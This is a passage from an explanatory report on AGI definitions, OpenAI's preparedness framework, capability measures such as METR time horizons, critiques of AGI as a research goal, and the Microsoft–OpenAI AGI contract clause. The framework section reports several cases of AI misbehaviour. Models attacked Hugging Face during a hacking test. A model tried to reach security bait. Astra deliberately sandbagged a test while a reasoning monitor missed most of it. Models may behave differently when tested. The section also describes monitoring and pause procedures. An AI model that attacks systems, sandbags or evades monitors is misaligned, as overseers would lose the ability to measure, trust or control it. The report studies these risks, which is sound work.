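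It is less clear that OpenAI did what the framework says to do at Critical. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it paused one kind of training, reinforcement learning, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls. The two-week pause followed the attack on Hugging Face in July, so it wasn't simply a response to the threshold.

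OpenAI could argue that a halt was necessary only until it had specified its safeguards. But it specified Astra's safeguards while developing the model, and under the framework, an update was expected before any model reached Critical. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the framework.

As safeguards, OpenAI encrypted Astra's files and isolated the computers it ran on. OpenAI also trained Astra to resist users who try to trick it into helping with cyberattacks. In the company's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of such requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. Automated monitors check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. Inside the company, the most serious alerts page staff, who are supposed to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI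 estimates that this monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra would repeat the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack. It gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks, with the surrounding security systems as bait. Sol tried to get at the bait in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. This result is encouraging, but the system card warns that models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

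On 3 September OpenAI released the model to business users in its Daybreak programme, with a version for paying ChatGPT subscribers to follow. Both versions block the model's most advanced hacking abilities, according to Constantin's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). OpenAI planned to open those abilities first to a small group of testers and later to more defenders, through a scheme called Daybreak Blue.

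The other two ratings depended heavily on the details of the tests. Astra scored 63 percent on one biology test, below the 80 percent mark for High. But it had refused many questions, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90 percent. OpenAI rated the model High in biology as a precaution. For self-improvement, Astra had to find 41 real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix. It found 78 percent, below the mark for High.

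All such ratings are reliable only if the model tries to do well on the tests. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read Astra's reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of its deliberate mistakes, whereas it caught nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra did this without instruction, the company probably could not catch it reliably. A misaligned model with this skill might stay below a threshold by failing the test on purpose.

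### Time horizons

Another problem with tests is that models soon get nearly everything right, after which the score can't show further progress. METR's time horizon avoids this for as long as METR can find harder tasks. It is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes the three steps:

1. METR records how long skilled people take to do various tasks, from a few seconds to many hours.
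2. It gives a model the same tasks and estimates how the model's chance of success falls as the human time rises.
3. The time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50 percent.

Suppose a model succeeds at 96 percent of tasks that take people 10 minutes, 80 percent of one-hour tasks, 50 percent of four-hour tasks and 20 percent of 16-hour tasks. Its time horizon is four hours, because METR uses a 50 percent success rate. At an 80 percent success rate, the horizon would be one hour. Both figures measure how long the tasks take people, and the model itself usually takes much less time.

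METR used to estimate that AI models' time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026, it put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with answers that METR can check.

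Forecasters have struggled to keep up with AI progress. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* reported the tenfold yearly rate and expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027, but it had not slowed by November. A METR employee made forecasts for 2026 in January and a month later considered the ones about software much too cautious (*I underestimated AI capabilities again*).

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are self-contained, while most real work depends on earlier conversations and familiarity with a project. A two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who knew the project well might need much less time. A horizon of 27 hours therefore doesn't mean that a model can replace an employee for three days.

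The measure is also a poor substitute for generality. METR's tasks are mostly about software, and a model's horizon can be very different on other kinds of tasks. When the UK AI Security Institute had Astra solve maths problems without writing out any reasoning, Astra's horizon was 31 minutes. A language model without a robot has no horizon for physical tasks, even simple ones such as loading a dishwasher.

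Long tasks are also expensive to create. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. If a model can do nearly all of those, its estimated horizon is little more than a guess about how it would do on longer ones. METR has since added harder tasks, but it prefers tasks with checkable answers, which leaves out work such as deciding which research question is worth asking.

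Time horizons are most useful for judging how close AI is to automating AI research, since so much of that research is programming. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments revise their plans if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. At METR's latest rate, horizons would grow from 27 hours to 80, or about two working weeks, in under six months.

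### A cap on how well models predict text

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders suggested returning to a single scale of ability, this time to set a limit. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki proposed perplexity as the shared measure. A week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on how far their systems may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that companies would need safeguards in place before each step up.

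Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the n tokens that actually came next, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. A model that gives one correct token a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8 has a perplexity of 4 over the two. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and a perfect predictor would score 1, so a cap on ability would be a minimum perplexity.

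Predicting text well can take a lot of knowledge. For example, understanding a proof helps in predicting its last line. Hutter has long argued that compressing text, which is mathematically equivalent to predicting it, requires intelligence, and he began offering prizes for text compression in 2006. A company can also calculate perplexity early in training, before it has turned a model into a useful agent. A cap might also hold back abilities that nobody had thought to include in a list of dangers.

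Companies would first have to agree on how to calculate perplexity. Suppose two models both give a whole passage a probability of 1 in 2⁶⁰. If one splits the passage into 20 tokens, its perplexity is 2³, or 8. If the other splits it into 30, its perplexity is 2², or 4, even though both predicted the passage equally well. Measuring per character would solve this, as long as everyone used the same text and nobody had trained on it.

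In December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He offered to collaborate but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that it is easy to game, and that a cap would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

The first objection is hard to answer. The software around a model can greatly improve what it achieves, as it did for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, without changing how well the underlying model predicts text. A company could game the cap by training a model to predict the test passages badly while leaving its other abilities intact. The third objection follows from how companies build models, first training them to predict text and then using reinforcement learning to make them better at tasks. Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without lowering its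 perplexity, so a company at the cap would do more of it. That would be unfortunate, because reinforcement learning is also where models learn to exploit flaws in how people score their work.

Perplexity also can't show how far a model's general ability exceeds people's. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even quite small language models, which were far below human level at nearly everything else. To choose the cap, companies would have to look at what models with a given perplexity could do, so they would still need the other tests.

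### Unlisted dangers and movable lines

The main advantage of a specific threshold is that people can act on it while they still disagree about AGI. OpenAI's promise to stop and assist a rival has never taken effect, whereas its cybersecurity threshold led it to restrict work on Astra within a day. The attack on Hugging Face three weeks earlier had surely made the company more cautious, but its staff at least knew from the framework what to look for.

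The drawback is that a framework can miss dangers that aren't on its list. OpenAI sets thresholds only for dangers that meet five criteria. The ability must have a plausible way to cause harm, and it must be measurable. The harm must be severe, impossible to bring about with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or irremediable. Requiring measurement makes sense, because a threshold is useless without a test, but it also excludes any danger that nobody has worked out how to test for. The last criterion excludes harms that build up slowly and could still be reversed, such as mass unemployment.

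Hacking was already on OpenAI's list of dangers when its models attacked Hugging Face, but the attack happened in an unexpected way, during a test of their hacking ability. The framework requires the strongest safeguards during development only for models rated Critical, and these models weren't. OpenAI admitted in August that its monitoring hadn't covered every training and testing run in which models could use tools.

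A developer can also respond to a danger for which it has no threshold. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding software flaws, and said its policy hadn't required the restriction. The decision was probably right, but it depended on Anthropic's judgement in a way that frameworks are meant to avoid.

The other serious weakness is that developers write the rules and can change them. Persuasion was one of the four categories in OpenAI's first framework. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* quotes the Critical threshold for persuasion as content able to "convince almost anyone to take action" on a belief against their natural interest. In 2025 OpenAI dropped the category because it didn't meet the new criteria. Mowshowitz agreed that society has to deal with much of the problem, but didn't think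 this excused OpenAI from tracking it. An ability to convince almost anyone of almost anything could surely cause severe harm.

The same revision lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must announce any such change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions help, but they tie the standard to whichever developer is least careful. Fortune (2025) reported that experts were split over the revision.

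Unclear wording in a rule can have the same effect as changing the rule. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its commitments by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, which the company had rated High in cybersecurity, without the required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI disputed this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). They disagreed over whether the rule covered every model with that rating or only those that could also work for long periods on their own. The 2025 critique of the framework had already qualified this requirement with the word "probably".

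The accusation mattered because a California law now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and they can be fined if they don't. The law lets each company choose its own thresholds. European rules go further by naming risks that developers must assess. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complied with both. It has risk tiers for cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation is close to the category the company had dropped a year earlier.

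## The dispute over whether AGI should set the agenda at all, 2021 to 2026

Suppose an employer uses a language model to sort job applications, and it rejects Black applicants more often than equally qualified white ones. None of OpenAI's thresholds would apply, because they cover only biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) mentions only two developers, NVIDIA and Cohere, whose safety frameworks deal with discrimination.

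Some researchers attribute this gap to setting priorities around AGI and its dangers. Much of their argument goes back to *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper in which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues warned about large language models' energy use, the prejudices in their training text, and people's readiness to credit them with understanding they lack. Gebru lost her job at Google in a dispute over the paper. In 2023, when Rolling Stone asked Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, about the risks she had described, he said that machines much smarter than people were a more serious threat than bias and discrimination.

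### Six traps

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, made a detailed case against AGI as the field's guiding goal. They describe six "traps" that make it harder to choose good goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each of them worse:

| Trap | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | People use one word for different goals and think they agree | News reports on progress towards "AGI" that don't mention whose definition they use |
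| Supercharging bad science | Vague concepts lead to claims that no experiment could refute | Calling it "imagination" when a model links objects to their visual context |
| Presuming value-neutrality | Researchers treat a choice about what is worth having as purely technical | Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure |
| Goal lottery | Money, fashion or luck makes a goal popular, whatever its merits | Chasing the top score on a popular test |
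| Generality debt | Calling a system "general" lets its makers put off deciding what it is for | Tests of "general" ability that bundle together tasks few users need |
| Normalized exclusion | The people affected, and experts from other fields, have no say in the goals | Image software that labelled Black people as gorillas, which companies hadn't properly fixed eight years later |

The illusion of consensus is the easiest trap to confirm, since companies that say they are building AGI mean different things by the term. Several of the other traps would exist even without the idea of AGI. For example, researchers chase high scores on tests of every kind, including tests of narrow tasks such as labeling photographs. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues claim only that AGI makes these problems worse, but they don't compare AI with fields that have more modest goals.

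"Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research" (2025) argues that researchers should set specific goals, pursue many of them at once, and give more people a say in choosing them. For example, a team might try to detect one kind of cancer earlier than radiologists can, and anyone could check whether it had succeeded. As support, the paper cites the history of neural networks, which the field neglected for decades while companies invested in expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules. But AGI was an unfashionable goal when Goertzel and Pennachin's book came out in 2007, so the same reasoning would have favoured letting a few people pursue it.

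Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest that if the field must have one overall goal, it should be to support and benefit human beings. That goal is vaguer than most definitions of AGI, and OpenAI already says its AGI will benefit all of humanity. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues can't rule out that a better definition, such as the Levels of AGI, might avoid the traps, but they think the words "intelligence" and "general" would attract hype however carefully researchers defined them.

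In a footnote, they acknowledge that agreement on a single goal may be crucial when people have to act together, as on climate change. Much of the dispute is about whether advanced AI is another such case.

### The values inside a definition

*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) had already examined the value judgements in definitions of AGI. It starts from the idea that "intelligence" is a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "healthy" does. Calling a machine intelligent partly means saying that it does something worth doing, so anyone who defines AGI has to decide what is worth doing.

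Morris and colleagues, for example, left physical work out of their levels without explaining why, although physical tasks seem no harder to test than mental ones. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test in which a machine has to go into an ordinary American home and make coffee. A system could reach the top of Morris and colleagues' scale and still fail this test. A definition limited to work at a computer makes people think more about office jobs and hacking, and less about robots or weapons.

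For safety, the most important choice in defining intelligence is whether to include judging which goals are worth pursuing. Legg and Hutter define it only as skill at achieving goals. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest that people might instead want machines that can question their goals and refuse bad ones. Such a machine might disobey a dictator, but it might also reject correction, which researchers working on corrigibility were trying to prevent.

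Concerns about safety can also influence a definition. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed testing whether an AI could turn $100,000 into $1 million within a few months. Morris and colleagues rejected this test partly because it might create alignment risks, even though they had presented their levels as a common language for comparing systems. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite this as a value judgement in an apparently neutral framework. They don't consider such judgements a flaw if people make them openly.

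### Who benefits from the term

Hanna and Bender argue in *The Myth of AGI* (2025) that the term's vagueness helps its promoters, who can use it to attract investment and public money without committing to deliver anything in particular. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) quotes the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calling AGI "purely a marketing term".

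According to Hanna and Bender, promises about AGI also give powerful people an excuse to neglect present problems. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said that people shouldn't worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI would solve climate change. The investor Marc Andreessen predicted that AI would "crash wages" but make goods almost free. California's governor suggested using AI to tackle homelessness, which Hanna and Bender see as a way of covering gaps in social services. They also say such promises helped motivate a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the US House of Representatives passed in May 2025 and the Senate later removed.

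Bender, Gebru and two co-authors had objected on similar grounds in March 2023, when thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. They thought the letter ignored harms that were already happening, including the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power.

Some people clearly do profit from the word, but a prediction that benefits someone can still be correct. Belief in very capable AI also doesn't always lead people to oppose regulation. Dario Amodei expected "powerful AI" within a few years, and he opposed the ban on state laws. Hanna and Bender's argument also depends on their view that chatbots are proficient only at predicting words. That view was doubtful in 2025, and it is untenable now that models of this kind have broken into Hugging Face. The attack also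 caused harm of a kind that had previously been only a future risk.

### The case for a distant goal

Defenders of AGI as a goal argue that it helps organise research. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) cites the AI researcher Pei Wang's view that a definition is the "cornerstone of a research paradigm". A shared goal can reveal gaps that nobody would notice if each team only improved its own product, such as long-term memory storage, which Hendrycks and colleagues scored at zero. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) argues for combining many specialised systems instead of building ever larger general ones, but still calls AGI a "useful reference point" for how much the specialised systems should be able to do together.

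*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that people aren't truly general either, so copying their range of abilities is too limited an aim. A shared goal organises research only if people agree on what it is. The case for a shared goal is therefore stronger for a specific target, such as the level DeepMind chose for its safety plan, than for the word "AGI".

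A stronger argument, which DeepMind's safety plan also considered, is that people have to prepare for severe risks before there is clear evidence of them. Suppose a safeguard takes five years to develop, and the first clear sign of a danger comes two years before the danger becomes severe. Researchers who wait for the sign will finish three years after the danger becomes severe. Those who start early will sometimes prepare for a danger that never arrives, but that is the less serious mistake if the harm is irreversible. Early research can prove useful, as Christiano and colleagues' 2017 work on human feedback did when companies needed to train chatbots, but much of MIRI's work on ideal agents did not.

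But this argument doesn't require AGI as a goal. Researchers could have prepared for AI that finds software flaws without deciding whether it would be generally intelligent, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues could accept this preparation as one of their specific goals.

The last reply is that work on present and future systems overlaps. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 papers on AI safety. Both fields study how to explain a model's decisions, how to test models reliably, and what happens when conditions change after training. They overlap most directly on human values. A company that trains a model on people's ratings has to choose whose ratings to use, which is an ethical problem, and make sure the model follows them, which is a safety problem.

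The two fields study overlapping subjects but have done little joint work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model judge how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' ideas. They classified 95.4 percent of the papers as disengaged and 59 papers as seriously bringing the fields together. None of those 59 dealt with making models robust against hostile inputs, while about a fifth of the disengaged papers did.

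### Defining the field by catastrophe

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, defend a simple definition, under which a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They think many safety researchers would accept this if asked, but often treat the field as being about catastrophes caused by future systems. That narrower definition has several consequences:

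- Research on bias, misinformation, privacy, economic harm and the environment becomes marginal.
- Experts on those subjects have less influence when governments ask for advice about AI safety.
- Research on today's models counts only if someone argues that its lessons will carry over to future ones. Two teams could run the same experiments, and only the team that added this argument would be doing AI safety.
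- Companies can talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini also think the boundary hides common causes. A language model can produce both hate speech and instructions for making a bomb because its training text contained both. Removing such material could help with either problem.

Some people worry that a broader definition would take effort away from preventing catastrophes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that researchers could still give priority to projects aimed at catastrophes if those projects would prevent the most harm, though they suspect that many wouldn't. But such comparisons depend on probabilities nobody can measure. Suppose one project is certain to save 100 lives and another has a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion. The second saves 1,000 lives on average, so it looks better. If its chance of success is instead one in a hundred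 million, it saves only 10 on average, and the first project is better. A broader definition would get both projects considered, but it wouldn't show which one to fund.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition also leaves out concerns that don't involve preventing future harm, so they place much of the research on power, legitimacy and justice outside AI safety. For example, someone whose loan application an algorithm has rejected may want an explanation and a chance to appeal, even if neither would prevent harm.

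### What counts of papers and grants can show

Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers that ten AI conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025. Safety grew from 0.5 to 6.4 percent of the papers, while ethics stayed between 5 and 7 percent. This is some evidence that concern about catastrophe didn't displace research on ethics, though ethics might have grown faster without the competition.

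Most of the safety papers weren't directly about catastrophes. Of the 2,182 that Silva and Oduro found, 72 percent were about interpreting models, attacking their safeguards or training them to behave well. Only 28 were mainly about deception, dangerous abilities, biological risks or controlling untrusted models. The real number is higher, because safety researchers publish much of their work on company websites or as preprints, which this study didn't cover. About 11 percent of the safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, not counting general references to catastrophe, compared with 78 percent of the ethics abstracts. Only eight of the safety abstracts mentioned race.

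The totals depend heavily on what counts as safety. Silva and Oduro found nearly twice as many ethics papers as safety papers over the six years. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found almost equal numbers at an overlapping set of conferences, 2,959 on ethics and 2,874 on safety. One reason is that they counted as safety the work on making models reliable and explaining their decisions, while Silva and Oduro gave it a separate category. Neither study sorted papers by whether the harm was present or future, and many would be hard to classify. For example, an experiment in which researchers trick a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions concerns a product people already use and is also practice for dealing with stronger models.

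Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction claim more directly, in three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence about the public, but legislators and funders may behave differently because their time and money are limited.

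Funding figures are even less helpful. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave 86 percent of its 2025 money to AI, but that fund exists partly to reduce global catastrophic risks. Granted AI's *AI Ethics Grants* describes Humanity AI, a $500 million programme that ten foundations started in October 2025, as the biggest development in funding for responsible AI. Both kinds of work therefore have wealthy supporters, but these figures don't show how the whole field's money divides between present and future harms. They also cover only philanthropy, which government funding overtook around 2023, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*.

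### What official documents cover instead

Official documents have mostly avoided the dispute by using a different category. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), the first edition of the Singapore research priorities, covers general-purpose AI and defines AGI only in its glossary. The 2026 edition has the same focus and explicitly excludes narrow systems such as self-driving cars. It also covers present harms, including fake sexual images and chatbots that have encouraged vulnerable people's harmful beliefs.

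The Singapore list excludes some of the best-documented cases of discrimination. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care by predicting how much each would cost. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white ones, the program underestimated how much help Black patients needed. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of the patients selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The program is too narrow for the Singapore list because it only predicts costs.

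The European Union's AI Act regulates narrow systems according to their use, with special duties for AI in areas such as hiring, credit and policing. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, and the strictest apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer can contest this, and the European Commission can also designate models that took fewer.

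A computing threshold lets a developer know early which rules will probably apply, without any argument about AGI. But it is only a rough guide to danger. Better methods can produce the same abilities with less computation, and a model can achieve more after training if it reasons for longer before answering. The Act also leaves a gap around specialised biological models. In 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used AI models of DNA to design working viruses that infect bacteria. Such a model probably isn't general-purpose, because it can't do much besides biology, and the Act exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research.

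In the United States, the official term for all AI is now "Super Intelligence", which usually means only its most extreme form. The term now covers even spam filters, which are nothing like the superintelligence Bostrom defined. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the order in the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which told federal agencies to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence". Free Press Journal's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that the change applies to official communications, websites, reports and policy documents, but not to existing laws.

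The new name for AI, "Super Intelligence", doesn't change which risks the government is responsible for, but it makes them harder to discuss. A federal report on "the risks of Super Intelligence" could be about biased hiring software or about machines escaping human control. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found in December that some agencies were still using "AI".

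A legal definition of "super intelligence" could matter more. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reports that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft one. Federal law already defines AI broadly enough to cover most software that makes predictions or recommendations. If Congress replaced "AI" with the new term and kept that definition, only the name would change, but if it adopted Bostrom's meaning, the law would no longer cover hiring software or spam filters.

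## AGI clauses in contracts, 2019 to 2026

From 2019 until April 2026, OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft, its largest investor, had an AGI clause. If OpenAI built AGI, Microsoft would lose its rights to some of OpenAI's technology, and in later versions some payments would stop as well. The companies changed the terms several times:

| Terms | Who decides | On what evidence | What Microsoft would lose |
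|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's nonprofit board | The Charter's definition, with no published test | Any right to the AGI system |
| 2023 (added test) | OpenAI, with Microsoft's approval | Ability to earn about $100 billion for early investors | The same |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and an expert panel verifies it | Not published | Its share of OpenAI's revenue, exclusive rights, and access to research methods |
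| February 2026 | No change | No change | No change |
| April 2026 | Nobody | None | Nothing |

### The licence for "pre-AGI" technology

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. In its announcement, OpenAI (2019) said it planned to pay for more computing power by licensing "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. It said that building a product was the obvious way to raise the money but would mean changing its focus.

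In the announcement, AGI meant a system that could reach the level of a world expert in a field and master "more fields than any one human", as if it combined the skills of Curie, Turing and Bach. The contract used a different definition, which became public only in 2026, when the agreement was an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes it. The wording is almost the same as the Charter's, except that "highly autonomous systems" has become "a highly autonomous system". Microsoft could have used the singular to argue that a collection of specialised programs didn't count, however much work they did together. The contract also set a lower standard than the announcement, because a system that did most paid jobs slightly better than people do would qualify as AGI without reaching the level of a world expert.

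CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* quotes a passage from OpenAI's website that left the nonprofit's board to decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI. OpenAI published no test for the board to apply. Siegler, who writes about the technology business, says the board had to consult Microsoft and calls the arrangement a huge conflict of interest. If the board declared that a new system was AGI, Microsoft would have no rights to it but would keep its rights to older models.

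OpenAI had also capped investors' profits, with anything above the cap going to the nonprofit. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, doubted that the cap would matter much. In a 2019 email that GeekWire found among the court documents, she pointed out that it was larger than 90 percent of public companies. The AGI clause was therefore the more serious limit on Microsoft's gains, since it could take effect long before investors reached the cap.

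### The $100 billion test

Microsoft invested another $10 billion in OpenAI in January 2023, and that year the two companies agreed on a financial test for AGI. *Leaked Documents Show OpenAI Has a Very Clear Definition of 'AGI'* (Maxwell, 2024) describes AGI under this test as a system that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. According to the original report in The Information, quoted by Willison, that was roughly the maximum total profit that OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to receive.

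The number therefore makes more sense as a repayment rule than as a definition of intelligence. Once OpenAI could pay its early investors all it had promised, they would have no further claim on its most valuable technology. Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 fit this reading, since the company was aiming for nearly the whole sum, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026).

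Reports differ on how the profit test related to the board's power to declare AGI. The Information wrote that OpenAI would achieve AGI "only when" it met the test. Wired reported in June 2025 that the contract still let the board declare AGI under the Charter's definition, at the risk of a lawsuit, and that the profit test defined a separate "sufficient AGI", which Microsoft had to approve.

Profit is an unreliable test of general intelligence. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising. An OpenAI program that only chose advertisements would pass the test if it were equally profitable. A system that could do every job might fail it if OpenAI let anyone download the system free, because competitors would offer the same system at little more than the cost of running it, and OpenAI might never make a profit from it.

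A system that OpenAI gave away for free might still meet the definition because of the word "ability", since OpenAI could have made $100 billion by charging for it. But an auditor couldn't confirm that from OpenAI's accounts. Someone would have to estimate what customers would have paid, what rivals would have charged and how much OpenAI would have spent. Even actual profit depends on choices unrelated to the system's ability. If a system brings in $60 billion a year and OpenAI spends all of it on computers to train its successor, OpenAI makes no profit.

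In practice the profit test favoured Microsoft, because OpenAI was losing money. Windows Central's *A leaked document suggests OpenAI will hit AGI* mentions a forecast that OpenAI would lose $44 billion before its first profit in 2029. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* concluded that OpenAI was more stuck with Microsoft than Microsoft was with OpenAI.

### What control of the declaration was worth

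The following figures are invented. Suppose a new OpenAI system brings in $50 billion a year, and OpenAI pays 20 percent of this, or $10 billion, to Microsoft. Microsoft earns another $5 billion a year from its own products that use the system. If Microsoft lost its licence, OpenAI could sell the same rights to another company for $4 billion a year. OpenAI can plausibly declare AGI now, or it can wait three years.

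| Terms | OpenAI gains by declaring now | Microsoft loses |
|---|---|---|
| Board decides, Microsoft loses everything | 3 × ($10bn + $4bn) = $42bn | 3 × ($10bn + $5bn) = $45bn |
| October 2025, if the panel agrees at once | 3 × $10bn = $30bn | 3 × $10bn = $30bn |
| April 2026 | $0 | $0 |

The middle row leaves out exclusive rights and research methods, which are harder to price. Quartz (2026) reports testimony that Microsoft had collected about $9.5 billion in revenue through the partnership, which gives a sense of the real scale.

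While OpenAI's board had the power to decide when AGI had been reached, OpenAI and Microsoft could disagree about whether the same system qualified, and each would have tens of billions of dollars at stake in the answer. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in February 2025 that companies announcing their own AGI milestones were engaged in "nonsensical benchmark hacking", and that he would look instead for the world economy to grow by 10 percent a year. That may well be his sincere view, but his test would also have kept Microsoft's licence in force for a long time.

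The clause had value even if OpenAI never used it. Suppose both companies think there is a 20 percent chance that OpenAI would declare AGI now and win the resulting lawsuit. On average, the clause then costs Microsoft 0.2 × $45 billion = $9 billion and is worth 0.2 × $42 billion = $8.4 billion to OpenAI. Both would be better off if Microsoft paid OpenAI something between those two amounts to give it up, and they would avoid legal fees. Windows Central reported in 2025 that Microsoft was worried about a premature declaration during its negotiations with OpenAI. Microsoft could have sued for bad faith, but the case might have dragged on.

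### The expert panel and the end of the clause

Under the terms of 28 October 2025, OpenAI no longer had the final decision on whether it had reached AGI. An independent expert panel would verify any declaration (OpenAI, 2025). The panel couldn't start the process itself, so if OpenAI made no declaration, Microsoft would keep its rights. The companies didn't publish who would be on the panel, who would choose its members or what standard they would apply. Siegler wondered how experts would define AGI when the rest of the world couldn't.

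Less now depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 and would include models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Verification of AGI would end Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue and its exclusive rights. It would also end Microsoft's access to confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030. But the companies didn't count a model's weights or architecture as research methods, so Microsoft could keep the AGI system and would lose only some of the knowledge of how OpenAI had made it.

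Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, which The Decoder notes had been barred until 2030. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone declared AGI, it had to keep its models below certain computing thresholds. These were far above the size of the systems then used to train leading models, so they were unlikely to limit Microsoft soon.

On 27 February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their contract's definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it, remained the same. Outsiders learned very little from this, because the companies still hadn't published either one.

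Two months later the clause apparently ended. Under the terms Microsoft (2026) published on 27 April, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The percentage is unchanged, and *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* gives it as 20 percent, but the total is now capped. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, though not exclusively, and no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

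The announcement doesn't contain the term AGI. Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the clause was no longer in effect, and the consultancy Directions on Microsoft (2026) read it the same way. If they are right, the companies replaced a question nobody could answer with a date and a sum of money, presumably because they wanted to plan ahead.

### Amazon's investment

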